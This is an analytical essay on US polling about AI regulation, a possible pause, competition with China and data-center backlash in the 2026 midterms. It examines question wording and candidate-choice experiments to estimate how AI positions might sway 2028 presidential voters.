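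A pause had a 17-point advantage on that question, which set the risks of AI against its benefits and did not mention other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Many, particularly Trump's voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over countries such as China.

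Change Research, a polling firm, found more support for restraint. In its April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority chose stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding the American lead to China. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when a majority also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, but most choose safety when they can't have both.

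The result most likely differs from Politico's because "stricter rules" are milder than slowing down. The AI Policy Institute's respondents likewise preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban. A presidential candidate who promised strict rules could probably survive being accused of helping China, but the accusation would be more dangerous to one who promised a pause.

### How much the wording matters

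Two poll questions from July 2024 seem to show that wording can reverse the majority. The AI Policy Institute put both to nearly 1,000 people, and Politico's newsletter published the results in Robertson (2024), *What voters want on AI from Trump*. When asked whether a second Trump administration should prioritize keeping Americans safe from AI or keeping the country ahead of China, respondents chose safety by 15 points. When the question was worded differently, they chose keeping advanced AI from China by 43 points.

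But the second question offered a choice between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure models that might protect free speech, so it did not set China against safety. Someone who cared only about safety could have chosen safety in the first question and the "China" option in the second. The two results are therefore consistent, although a campaign could quote either one to suggest that voters agreed with its position.

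On the first question, 48% of Trump's voters and 48% of Biden's put safety ahead of beating China at the time. The 14-point gap over a pause in Politico's 2026 poll comes from a different question, so it cannot prove that the parties have moved apart on this trade-off. But it is consistent with the growing partisan divide in other polls about AI.

Better evidence on the effect of wording comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, which asked people the same question before and after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The poll is undated but refers to a 2022 White House document. The table compares its results with those of three other polls, including a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll that TIME reported.

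| Poll | More cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| America's New Majority Project, first asking | Limit rapid development in the US | Allow rapid development | 66% to 19% |
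| America's New Majority Project, after raising China | Limit development in the US | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% to 33% |
| TIME, June 2024 | Use the US advantage to stop any country building powerful AI | Build powerful AI fast to outpace China | 50% to 23% |

Mentioning China does not by itself make people want to move faster on AI. In the Fox News poll that Balara reports, only two in ten respondents chose the faster option, even though it named China. But the careful option mentioned no drawback, so respondents may have assumed that the United States could be careful and still stay ahead.

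When America's New Majority Project described the possible downside of limits more clearly, the lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17, though half of respondents still wanted them. The same people answered both times, so differences between samples cannot explain the drop. However, the project presented only one side of the argument, and voters in a presidential campaign would also hear about the risks of racing.

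Another result in the same poll is closer to a real reversal. Although 66% initially wanted limits, 43%, which the project described as a plurality, agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. Some people evidently wanted limits while considering China the greater danger. They might support a candidate's safety rules at first but abandon them after a few months of advertisements about China.

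### Limits that also bind China

All these questions concern American restraint, and most don't say what China would do in return. That omission can change the result. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 35 of every 100 voters would accept a limit on American companies whatever China did, another 25 would accept one only if China adopted the same limit and inspectors could verify it, and the remaining 40 would oppose both. A limit on the United States alone would lose by 65 to 35, while a verified mutual limit would win by 60 to 40. Support for "slowing down AI" in a poll that didn't mention China could then be anywhere from 35% to 60%, depending on what people assumed China would do.

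Pollsters appear not to have asked Americans directly about a mutual, verified slowdown with China. The option in TIME's report comes from a different idea, in which the United States would use its own strength to stop every country, including itself, from building powerful AI. A voter could choose it out of a desire for safety or for American dominance.

Some surveys have asked about international limits on AI more generally. In March 2024, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland questioned 3,610 registered voters and found support for an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. In 2025, the university found that 74% wanted the United States to work toward a treaty, enforced by an agency, banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Support was down from 81% in 2024 and was nearly the same among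 Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

The weapons question is a fairly demanding test because respondents first heard arguments on both sides. One was that a country that gave up such weapons could be at a disadvantage against enemies that used them. Respondents found the arguments for a treaty more convincing, including the argument that the weapons might get out of control. But a ban on one kind of weapon would still let companies develop AI for medicine or business. A treaty that paused all advanced AI would require giving up much more, and support for it would probably be lower.

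Sargent and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 to see whether people who want their country to win the AI race would still trust an international body. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. Asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who did choose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, ahead of the US government or private firms alone.

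Sargent and colleagues also calculated how each attitude predicted the choice of institution, holding the other attitudes constant. Each additional point of importance that people gave to monitoring AI raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. Concern about Chinese dominance made no clear difference to that choice, but it made people more likely to choose the US government. So fear of China need not turn people against international management of AI. However, respondents may have pictured a partnership with Britain and Japan rather than with China, and the question was about who should run AI systems, not whether to slow them down.

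Even coordination with allies on standards gets only moderate support. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 55% of likely voters supported it and 26% opposed it. Republicans were more likely to support controls on exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries (72%) than coordination with allies (49%).

The biggest obstacle to an agreement with China is distrust. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Feelings toward China have improved since 2024, so distrust may be lower now. People can support an agreement with a government they distrust if they believe inspections would catch cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties on that basis. The poll question did not refer to inspections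 or the technical checks that the 17 senators requested.

Presidential candidates who proposed an agreement would therefore have to convince voters that they could negotiate one and catch China if it cheated. A Republican with a reputation for toughness might find that easier than a Democrat, especially among Trump voters who see a danger from AI but do not want the US to lose its lead. Proposing an agreement might not win many votes, though, because specific foreign policies mattered little in RePass's study.

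## How AI and China rank against voters' other concerns

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 US adults in July 2026, 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, but 2% named technology or AI as the issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Pew put the two questions to different random halves of its sample, which probably held similar opinions. The gap comes mostly from the difference between rating concern about one issue and choosing a single issue over all others.

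### Three ways to ask what matters

Rating questions, such as Pew's about economic concerns, let people give every issue a high score. In the July survey, 69% were very concerned about the cost of health care, 66% about the price of food and consumer goods, 64% about housing and 54% about electricity prices. Of the nine economic concerns listed, only unemployment and the stock market ranked below AI.

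A ranking question hides everything below a person's first choice. Suppose all 100 voters in a town considered the cost of living the most important issue and AI the second. All of them might call AI important if a pollster asked them to rate it, but none would pick it if they could choose only one issue.

An open-ended question also asks for one issue, but people have to think of it themselves instead of choosing from a list. To measure how much this matters, Daniller and colleagues asked people which one issue they would most like to hear the candidates in their district discuss. Half the sample answered in their own words, and the other half chose from the economy, immigration, foreign policy, healthcare, education and "other". Healthcare rose from 4% without a list to 19% with one, and the economy rose from 27% to 47%. Among people without a list, 27% gave no issue, compared with 2% of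 those with one.

AI was not on the list, so respondents could choose it only by selecting "other" and typing it in, which at most 3% did. When there was no list, 2% named technology or AI. Healthcare's jump suggests that more people might also choose AI if pollsters listed it.

### The rankings of 2026

Some pollsters did list AI, and it did no better. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) shows that 1% of the 1,012 likely voters Echelon Insights polled for the news company in June considered AI the biggest issue facing the country. In the *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), the progressive polling project Navigator Research found the same percentage among 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts in May.

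| Poll | What people had to name | AI | Security and foreign policy | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, May | Most important issue for Congress to make a top priority | 1% | National security 3%, foreign affairs 1%, conflict with Iran 2% | Inflation and the cost of living, 16% |
| Puck, June | Biggest issue facing the country | 1% | National security 4% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Pew, July, no list | Issue they most want candidates for Congress to discuss | 2% | Foreign policy 4% | Economy, 27% |

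Of the three questions, Puck's is the closest to a choice of president because it was about the country in general, while the other two were about Congress.

An issue could matter to nearly every voter and still always rank below the cost of living, like AI in the invented town. Puck also asked voters for their second biggest issue, which should reveal such a case. Another 3% chose AI, bringing its total to 4%, the same as taxes and drug abuse. In Navigator Research's survey, 2% chose AI first or second. Few voters, then, rank AI just below their top issue.

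Even so, more of Puck's respondents expected AI to harm humanity (43%) than to help it (36%), and 62% opposed having an AI data center built in their community. Most people with these views ranked other issues well above AI.

A ranking also depends on its categories, because a broad category can hold many answers that narrower ones would divide. In February 2026, 23% of Navigator Research's respondents picked threats to democracy. In May, Navigator added "integrity of elections" and "reining in government overreach" to the list. Threats to democracy fell to 12%, and the new items got 5% and 6%, for a combined 23%. Navigator had also changed the districts it surveyed, so the match may be partly luck.

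This could make AI look less important to voters than it is. A worker who fears losing a job to AI can choose "jobs and the economy", and a homeowner who blames data centers for a power bill can choose "cost of living". But someone who fears that AI will kill everyone has no obvious category to choose other than AI, except perhaps "national security". So probably few voters whose main concern is existential risk chose a broader category instead.

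Polls that ask voters to pick one issue are poor at ranking the less popular ones, because most voters pick the same few. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, ranks 39 issues by their importance to voters in early 2026. AI came 29th, but its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year.

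Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns on climate and energy, published a nearly identical result in February, with AI ranked 30th of 40 issues and rising fastest. It identified the method as a "maxdiff" experiment, in which each person sees a few issues at a time and picks the most and least important. Analysts combine thousands of these choices into one ranking. The two organisations probably used the same surveys, since both report that 64% of Americans think the country is rigged for the elite.

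An issue can more easily be the fastest riser when it starts low, and AI would have to overtake nine more issues to reach the middle of Blue Rose's list. It could keep rising, and the ranking predates Jacob Coxon's resignation and the other events of autumn 2026.

Even one per cent of the votes in a recent presidential election is about 1.5 million, enough to decide a close state if those voters were concentrated there and all switched to the same candidate. But the people who name AI don't all want the same thing. Some presumably care about jobs or about children using chatbots, and a few may want companies to develop AI faster. The share of voters who name AI is close to what RePass found in 1964 for the category that included the atomic bomb.

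### China is missing from the lists

None of these polls listed China separately. A voter who cared most about an agreement with Xi Jinping had to choose national security in Puck's poll, or either national security or foreign affairs in Navigator's. Pew coded open-ended answers about the rest of the world as foreign policy. Foreign policy was again at 4% among registered voters, compared with 29% for the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026).

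Therefore, probably no more than about 4% of voters put China first. The share is probably far lower, because the same categories also cover terrorism, alliances and every other foreign country. The share who put US-China cooperation on AI first must be even smaller.

People can have strong opinions about an issue they consider a low priority. In Puck's poll, 64% had an unfavourable opinion of China, and 35% had a very unfavourable one.

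Foreign affairs can rise quickly among voters' concerns, however. Daniller and colleagues include results from earlier telephone surveys that asked registered voters an almost identical question about what candidates should discuss. In 1998, only 3% or 4% named foreign policy or terrorism. In June 2002, nine months after the 11 September attacks, 26% did. The figure was still 21% in August 2006, during the Iraq war, but had dropped to 6% by June 2018.

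Those surveys used a different method from the 2026 one, but a change from 4% to 26% is too large for the difference in method to explain. An attack on American soil caused it. A crisis over Taiwan or a deadly accident involving AI might have a similar effect, and rankings from a quiet year would then be a poor guide to voters' concerns in the next presidential election.

### The figures of November 2026

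*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reported that in an NBC News exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted in the midterm elections, 56% rated AI and data centers as crucial or major in deciding whom to support for Congress. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reported that over half considered AI data centers a major factor, but added that data centers were not the most crucial issue.

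NBC and CBS both reported that 76% of voters opposed having a data center in their community. Both figures probably come from the same interviews, since American television networks have long shared the cost of exit polls.

It also isn't clear how much of the 56% is about AI itself rather than data centers. Lundry describes the item as "AI and data centers", so voters could have been thinking about any danger from AI. CBS News and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) both refer to "AI data centers", which limits the item to buildings, and CBS News interpreted the result that way.

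At the other extreme, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites falls between the two. The table lists these polls with several others, mostly from Lundry's collection. TrueDot, a polling firm, questioned 1,952 registered voters just before the election.

| Poll | What people did | Subject | Result |
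|---|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, one half of sample | Stated how much it influenced their vote | Candidates' positions on data centers | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| NBC exit poll | Rated it as a factor | AI and data centers | 56% crucial or major |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Rated its importance | Limiting data center construction | 42% very important or most important |
| TrueDot, other half | First stated whether it had any influence | Candidates' positions on data centers | 33% influenced |
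| AP Voter Poll | Rated it as a factor | AI data centers | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, most important issue | Picked one issue | Data centers | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | Picked one issue | AI data centers | 3% |
| Cygnal | Named what drove their vote | AI | 1% |

Part of the gap arises because the exit poll's 56% combines the 23% of voters who called the issue crucial with the 33% who called it major. In the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about one in four called AI data centers crucial, close to the exit poll's 23%.

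Another part comes from how easy the question makes it to answer that something did not matter. To test this, TrueDot split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote; 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. The question "how much?" assumes some influence, and many people go along with that assumption.

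OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey, and because it needs data centers, it would presumably welcome a finding that they don't lose candidates votes. That is a reason for caution about the 3%, but it is much less of a problem for the 24-point difference between the halves, because the random division made the two groups alike and OpenAI paid for both.

The remaining drop, from 33% to 3%, comes from making people choose among issues. TrueDot's respondents placed data centers 14th of 15. One survey therefore produced 57%, 33% and 3% in the same week, nearly the whole range between the exit poll and Cygnal. The polls could differ this much without any pollster having found an unusual group of voters and without opinion having changed between polls. They also asked about somewhat different subjects, and a person who wants limits on data center construction may not have wanted to name "AI" as the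 reason for their vote.

If the exit poll had offered the same easy opt-out, its 56% might have fallen to about a third. A third seems a fair estimate of the share of voters who gave data centers some weight in 2026, while around 3% gave them the most weight. Neither figure measures how many people voted differently because of data centers, because a loyal Democrat could truthfully report that the issue influenced their vote even if they would have voted Democratic anyway.

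Republicans are the clearest example of voters whose opinion of data centers did not change their vote. According to Lundry, 62% of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their community, but CBS News noted that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Even in the exit poll, AI and data centers came well behind other issues. Fifty-six per cent of voters called them a crucial or major factor, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. The average voter called almost four of these five issues crucial or major. People in Syracuse were just as ready to call issues important in 1972.

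The war in Iran shows that a low ranking doesn't prove an issue has no effect. Only 2% of Navigator Research's respondents had picked it as the top priority in May. Some voters may have changed their minds in the six months that followed, but the difference is surely due mainly to the question format. Many voters can hold a war against the governing party while worrying more about prices, and the same could be true of AI.

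In other surveys, people who voted in 2026 also put the economy first. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) surveyed 3,000 midterm voters and found that inflation and the cost of living motivated them most. Healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also motivated them, but AI was not among the main motives they named. CBS News (2026) reported that voters who considered the economy bad backed Democrats for the House, and that for the second election in a row, most voters called inflation a hardship.

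Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), based on the same 3,000 voters, reports that they preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by a double-digit margin. They could hold this preference even though AI was not among their main motives for voting.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, made the best case for taking the small numbers seriously. Hardly anyone would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024, so 3% is a large increase. Voters also object to data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, so some of their anger appears in polls as concern about the cost of living. TrueDot's results support this, since higher bills were the most common worry about data centers, at 23%.

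### Fear of data centers and fear of extinction

Reason's argument works for data centers but not for existential risk, because a person who expects to lose control of the future to a machine would not express that by naming grocery prices as a concern. The exit poll and the Reuters/Ipsos and Cygnal surveys had no separate question about existential risk.

Polling gives some indication of how much opposition to data centers comes from fear of uncontrollable AI. In a Stockton University poll reported by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Someone who objects to data centers because a company might use them to train an uncontrollable AI would object to them anywhere, so the extra 25 points of opposition must come from people with local reasons, such as noise, water or bills.

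When TrueDot's respondents gave their main worries about data centers, electricity bills came first, followed by AI harms (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). If the 33% whose votes were influenced by data centers were as likely as other respondents to name AI harms, then about 5% of voters were influenced by data centers and worried mainly about AI harms. This rough guess is too high for existential risk alone, because "AI harms" can also mean lost jobs, scams or surveillance. It also leaves out anyone who fears AI but has no interest in data centers.

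Some of the anger was about politicians more than technology. In the same survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% for the facilities themselves. Cygnal's Brent Buchanan had made a similar point before the election in Real Clear Politics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, arguing that people do not vote based on their view of data centers but do care about "being listened to". If he is right, a presidential candidate could benefit from the backlash by promising towns a veto over construction, without taking a position on superintelligence.

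Pollsters could settle much of this in 2028 with two questions. They could ask voters whether the presidential candidates' positions on keeping AI under human control influenced their vote at all. They could also ask which issue was most important to them, listing human control of AI as an option separate from data centers and jobs.

### Which party voters trust on AI

On AI, the size of each party's following depends on whether pollsters let people reject both.

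Fox News found in April 2026 that 51% preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans. That left only 3% for any other answer, so respondents evidently had little encouragement to choose neither party. When Daniller and colleagues offered that option in July, 51% chose it, while 24% agreed with the Republicans on AI policy and 21% with the Democrats. Similarly, 39% trusted neither party in AP-NORC's September poll.

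People who picked a party split close to evenly in all three polls, with about 53% choosing the Democrats in the Fox News poll, 47% in Pew's and 52% in AP-NORC's. The full results look very different mainly because the share who chose neither party varied. The gap between the parties on this measure also seems not to have widened during 2026, even though Democrats became more worried about AI than Republicans.

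A much larger Democratic lead appeared after the election. An exit poll for Climate Power by Hart Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that voters in battleground areas favoured the Democrats by 21 points on AI data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on energy costs, so it had an interest in the result. The respondents had also just voted in an election that Democrats won comfortably, and the question was about data centers.

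The lead is still plausible. Reason observed that Trump was perhaps the only national politician to speak well of data centers, so voters could see a difference. CBS News also found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but that alone is weak evidence because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers anyway (87%, compared with 62% of Republicans). Nobody has shown a comparable lead for either party on preventing an AI catastrophe.

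Pew asked about 12 policy areas, and AI had by far the largest share of respondents who agreed with neither party. The budget deficit came next, at 33%. Only 17% strongly agreed with either party on AI, compared with 43% on immigration. A presidential nominee in 2028 would therefore find fewer voters firmly attached to a party's position on AI than on most issues, and could build a reputation on AI that the party does not yet have.

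## Experiments and questions about hypothetical candidates

Pollsters ask about hypothetical candidates because it is hard to know in advance whether a reputation on AI would win a presidential nominee votes. The simplest method is a hypothetical-vote question, in which pollsters ask people whether a stance would make them more or less likely to support a candidate. A pollster might ask, "Would you be more likely to vote for a presidential candidate who promised to slow down AI?"

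Questions that ask whether a stance would make people more likely to vote for a candidate nearly always overstate the stance's effect. Respondents learn only one thing about the candidate and can approve of it without giving anything up. In a real election, voting for the candidate who would slow down AI might also mean voting for the other party, or for higher taxes. Some people who answer "more likely", such as loyal party supporters, would also vote the same way regardless of the stance.

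Questions about a hypothetical candidate also usually leave out the rival, although a ban's appeal depends on what the rival offers. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 57% of likely voters chose to ban local data centers when the alternative was data centers without AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centers with safety and security rules.

### What pollsters have asked

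Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports polling published by the Rainey Center, a think tank, in which 81% of American voters called it essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question concerns the presidency, but respondents rated the plan's importance without comparing it with other issues. The wording also combines regulation with job protection, so someone who only wants help for laid-off workers would give the same answer as someone who fears extinction. Respondents weren't told what the plan should contain, so people who want a ban on superintelligence and people who want light rules could both ask for a clear plan, and hardly anyone would prefer a candidate without one.

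In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters directly about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The Future of Life Institute published the firm's earlier survey of 2,000 adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

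Despite the headline, the 58% measures opinion and not votes.

Toscano and Stone (2026) improved on the usual hypothetical-vote question in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against "preemption", a federal law that stops states from regulating AI. They asked each person about either the Democratic or the Republican candidate for Congress in their district, choosing the party at random. They also randomly assigned the candidate one of three positions: support for making AI companies liable for harm to children, for preemption, or for faster permits to generate power for AI data centers.

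Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harming children. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, even among Republican-leaning voters. Republican-leaning voters in the states where he did worst favoured Republican candidates who supported it.

Toscano and Stone assigned the positions at random, so they could compare them fairly. If some people answer "more likely" to almost anything, they inflate the results for all three positions about equally. But the answers are not votes, and Toscano and Stone advise caution about what people report. The contrast between states is also less certain than it looks, because two parties, three positions, three groups of states and two kinds of voter make 36 combinations, with an average of about 170 people in each. Most of the extra interviews took place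 in the Republican states, so the groups elsewhere must have been smaller.

None of the three positions was about losing control of AI.

### How a candidate-choice experiment works

A candidate-choice experiment gives the respondent a rival candidate and other issues to consider. The researcher first lists the traits that candidates can have and the possible versions of each. A computer then creates two candidates by drawing a version of every trait at random. This made-up pair is one of many that a respondent might see:

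| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Republican | Democrat |
| Advanced AI | Slow it down | Let companies set the pace |
| Income tax | Keep it as it is | Cut it |
| Experience | Governor | Senator |

The respondent chooses one of the two, then sees a new pair and chooses again, usually several times. We can't tell much from a single choice, since someone who picked Candidate A may have been thinking of the party or the tax. But over thousands of choices, the candidates who would slow AI down are Republicans as often as Democrats, and they want to cut taxes as often as the other candidates do. If respondents choose them more often than the others, the position on AI must be the reason.

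The average effect of a position is how much more often respondents chose candidates who held it than candidates who did not. If respondents chose 53% of the candidates who would slow AI down and 47% of the others, the average effect would be 6 percentage points. Political scientists call this the "average marginal component effect". It averages over all the parties, tax policies and opponents in the experiment, so the effect in a particular contest could be larger or smaller.

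The average effect depends on how strongly people feel as well as on how many agree. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters want an AI slowdown, and a candidate's promise of one makes each of them 5 percentage points more likely to choose that candidate. The other 40 oppose a slowdown, and the promise makes each of them 20 points less likely to choose the candidate. The average effect is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20, or −5 points, so the candidate would lose votes by promising something most voters want.

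### How much any issue matters

*Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making* (Alvarez and Morrier, 2025) used such an experiment to measure how much different issues matter to voters. YouGov interviewed 2,109 registered voters between 9 and 18 November 2022, just after that year's midterm elections. Respondents first said whether they supported or opposed each of 19 proposals, on subjects from abortion to the minimum wage. They then made six choices, each between two invented candidates for Congress. For each choice, they saw whether each candidate agreed or disagreed with two of the proposals, but no party labels or personal details.

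Alvarez and Morrier compared how often people chose a candidate who agreed with them on an issue with how often they chose one who disagreed. With this measure, an issue that everyone cares about shows an effect even when voters divide evenly on it, whereas in a simple average supporters and opponents would cancel out. In the made-up example above, their measure would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 points. It shows how much the issue matters to voters but not which side gains from it.

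People were 35.7 points more likely to choose a candidate who shared their view on replacing the Electoral College, which elects presidents state by state, with a national popular vote. This was the largest effect for any issue. The effect was 35.4 points for a federal right to abortion, 32.9 for letting illegal immigrants stay legally and 23.9 for cutting defense spending. It was smallest, at 14.1 points, for cutting the top rate of income tax to 35%. On five proposals about climate change, the effect ranged from 24.7 to 28.9 points, so the exact wording made little difference there.

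These effects are far too large to apply to a real election. Respondents had only two issues to consider and no party to be loyal to, so even a minor issue could decide their choice. All 19 proposals had a statistically significant effect. A position on AI would almost certainly have one too in such an experiment, so finding one would prove little. AI's rank among the issues would be more useful to know.

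Alvarez and Morrier did not include AI or China. The closest comparison is with polls that ask people which issues matter to them, and it suggests that their answers can be a poor guide to how they choose candidates. By early 2026, AI had passed guns, climate change and abortion in Blue Rose Research's (2026) ranking of issues by importance, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*. Yet abortion had nearly the largest effect of any issue in the 2022 experiment. Abortion may matter less to voters now, but a candidate's position on AI still seems unlikely to move more votes than a position on abortion.

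Issues on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed more tended to matter more in the experiment. The correlation was 0.58, so the size of the disagreement accounted for about a third of the variation in importance. How evenly the public as a whole was divided made no clear difference.

If the same is true of AI, proposals that both parties' voters support, such as an off switch, would change few votes. A proposal to pause AI might change more because the parties' voters are further apart on it. But Alvarez and Morrier could not tell whether division makes an issue important or importance makes it divisive. Respondents may also have guessed the candidates' parties from their positions. After the autumn of 2026, many Americans would probably assume that a candidate who wanted to pause AI was a Democrat, and some Republicans would reject the candidate for that reason alone.

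Some AI positions don't suit this method at all. Alvarez and Morrier give the example of a proposal that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should combat inflation. Politicians don't disagree about whether it should. "Humans should keep control of AI" has the same flaw, since it is also a valence appeal.

### When a principle competes with party

Party labels make a large difference to how voters respond to a candidate's positions. In a national candidate-choice experiment published in 2020, some invented candidates took positions, such as ignoring court rulings, that violated democratic principles most Americans say they support. Such a position lost a candidate nearly 12% of the vote on average, but only about 3.5% in pairings that combined party and policy as real American elections usually do.

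A simple model of voting explains why the loss shrinks. Let D be how much a voter prefers Candidate A to Candidate B on everything except the principle. The chance that the voter chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^−D), which is 50% when D is 0 and approaches 100% as D grows. Suppose A takes a position the voter dislikes, and this subtracts 0.5 from D. If the voter had no preference between the candidates, the chance of choosing A falls from 50% to 38%. If D was 3, as it might be for a party loyalist, the chance falls only from 95% to 92%. The loyalist dislikes the position just as much but has much stronger reasons to stay with A. The further apart the two parties are, the more voters have preferences as strong as the loyalist's.

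Like democratic principles, keeping AI under human control has nearly everyone's support, and few people have had to give up anything for it. Many of the 83% of Republicans who want an off switch would therefore probably still vote for a Republican presidential nominee who opposed one. In a presidential primary, D is usually closer to 0, so a candidate's position on AI would matter more.

### An experiment on AI danger

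*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment of the same kind in seven countries, but people chose between proposals for regulating AI instead of between candidates. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, who would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People generally preferred safety to innovation, public authorities to private companies, and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety was strongest among people who considered AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally.

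The preference for international rules is encouraging for candidates who want an agreement with China. But the proposals did not name China, so people may have had friendlier governments in mind. People also chose between two sets of rules and could not choose a tax cut instead, so the experiment cannot show whether AI would affect their vote.

Neither this experiment nor Toscano and Stone's isolates the effect of a presidential candidate's position on existential risk. An experiment that did so would give the invented candidates party labels and positions on prices, health care and immigration, since those are the issues AI has to compete with. Candidates would then take one of several positions on AI:

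- leave the pace of development to companies
- slow development until companies can prove that humans will keep control
- slow development by the same amount, to protect jobs
- slow development to keep control, but only if China accepts the same limit and inspectors can check it

If candidates who gave human control as their reason did better than those who gave jobs, the fear of losing control would be adding support beyond what concern about jobs adds. Comparing the two positions on human control, one with a condition about China and one without, would show how much the condition helps. Some respondents should see two candidates from the same party, as in a primary. Some should also read a rival's reply that a slowdown would let China win, because support for limits fell sharply when America's New Majority Project raised that threat.

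Such an experiment would have to be large. With only two positions on AI, 2,000 people making six choices each would give a margin of error of at least 1.3 points. An effect of 1 point could decide a close presidential election, yet researchers could easily miss it and conclude that AI made no difference. Halving the margin would take about 8,000 people, and testing all four positions would take more.

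### Which messages about AI appeal to voters

A candidate who wants an AI slowdown also has to decide how to argue for it. Toscano and Stone tested five real quotations about AI, shown in random order and without the speakers' names.

| Speaker | Argument | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% |
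| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, then a White House adviser | Remove red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Pope's statement probably did well partly because it is hard to disagree with. Hawley's result is more informative, because he attacked AI harshly and still won more agreement than any of the three who praised it. Andreessen's claim divided people almost evenly, with 31% disagreeing. But the quotations differ in length, tone and subject, so the test can't show which of these affected agreement, and none was about extinction.

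Hiding the names kept people from simply siding with their own party, as many would in a campaign. It probably also helped Altman's argument, which some voters would like less if they knew it was his. Harbath reports that voters want the heads of tech companies to stay out of politics entirely, by 54% to 15%.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared the extinction argument for AI safety with other arguments. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using the same "maxdiff" method as Climate Power. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, with four messages in each.

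Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They conclude that campaigners should talk about harms people can picture in their own lives. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, also lists job losses and the effects on children among its five main challenges.

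They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death; they underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of very rapid progress in AI seems unrealistic to them; and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The test did not examine these explanations separately, and the ranking could have been the same if people simply thought extinction unlikely.

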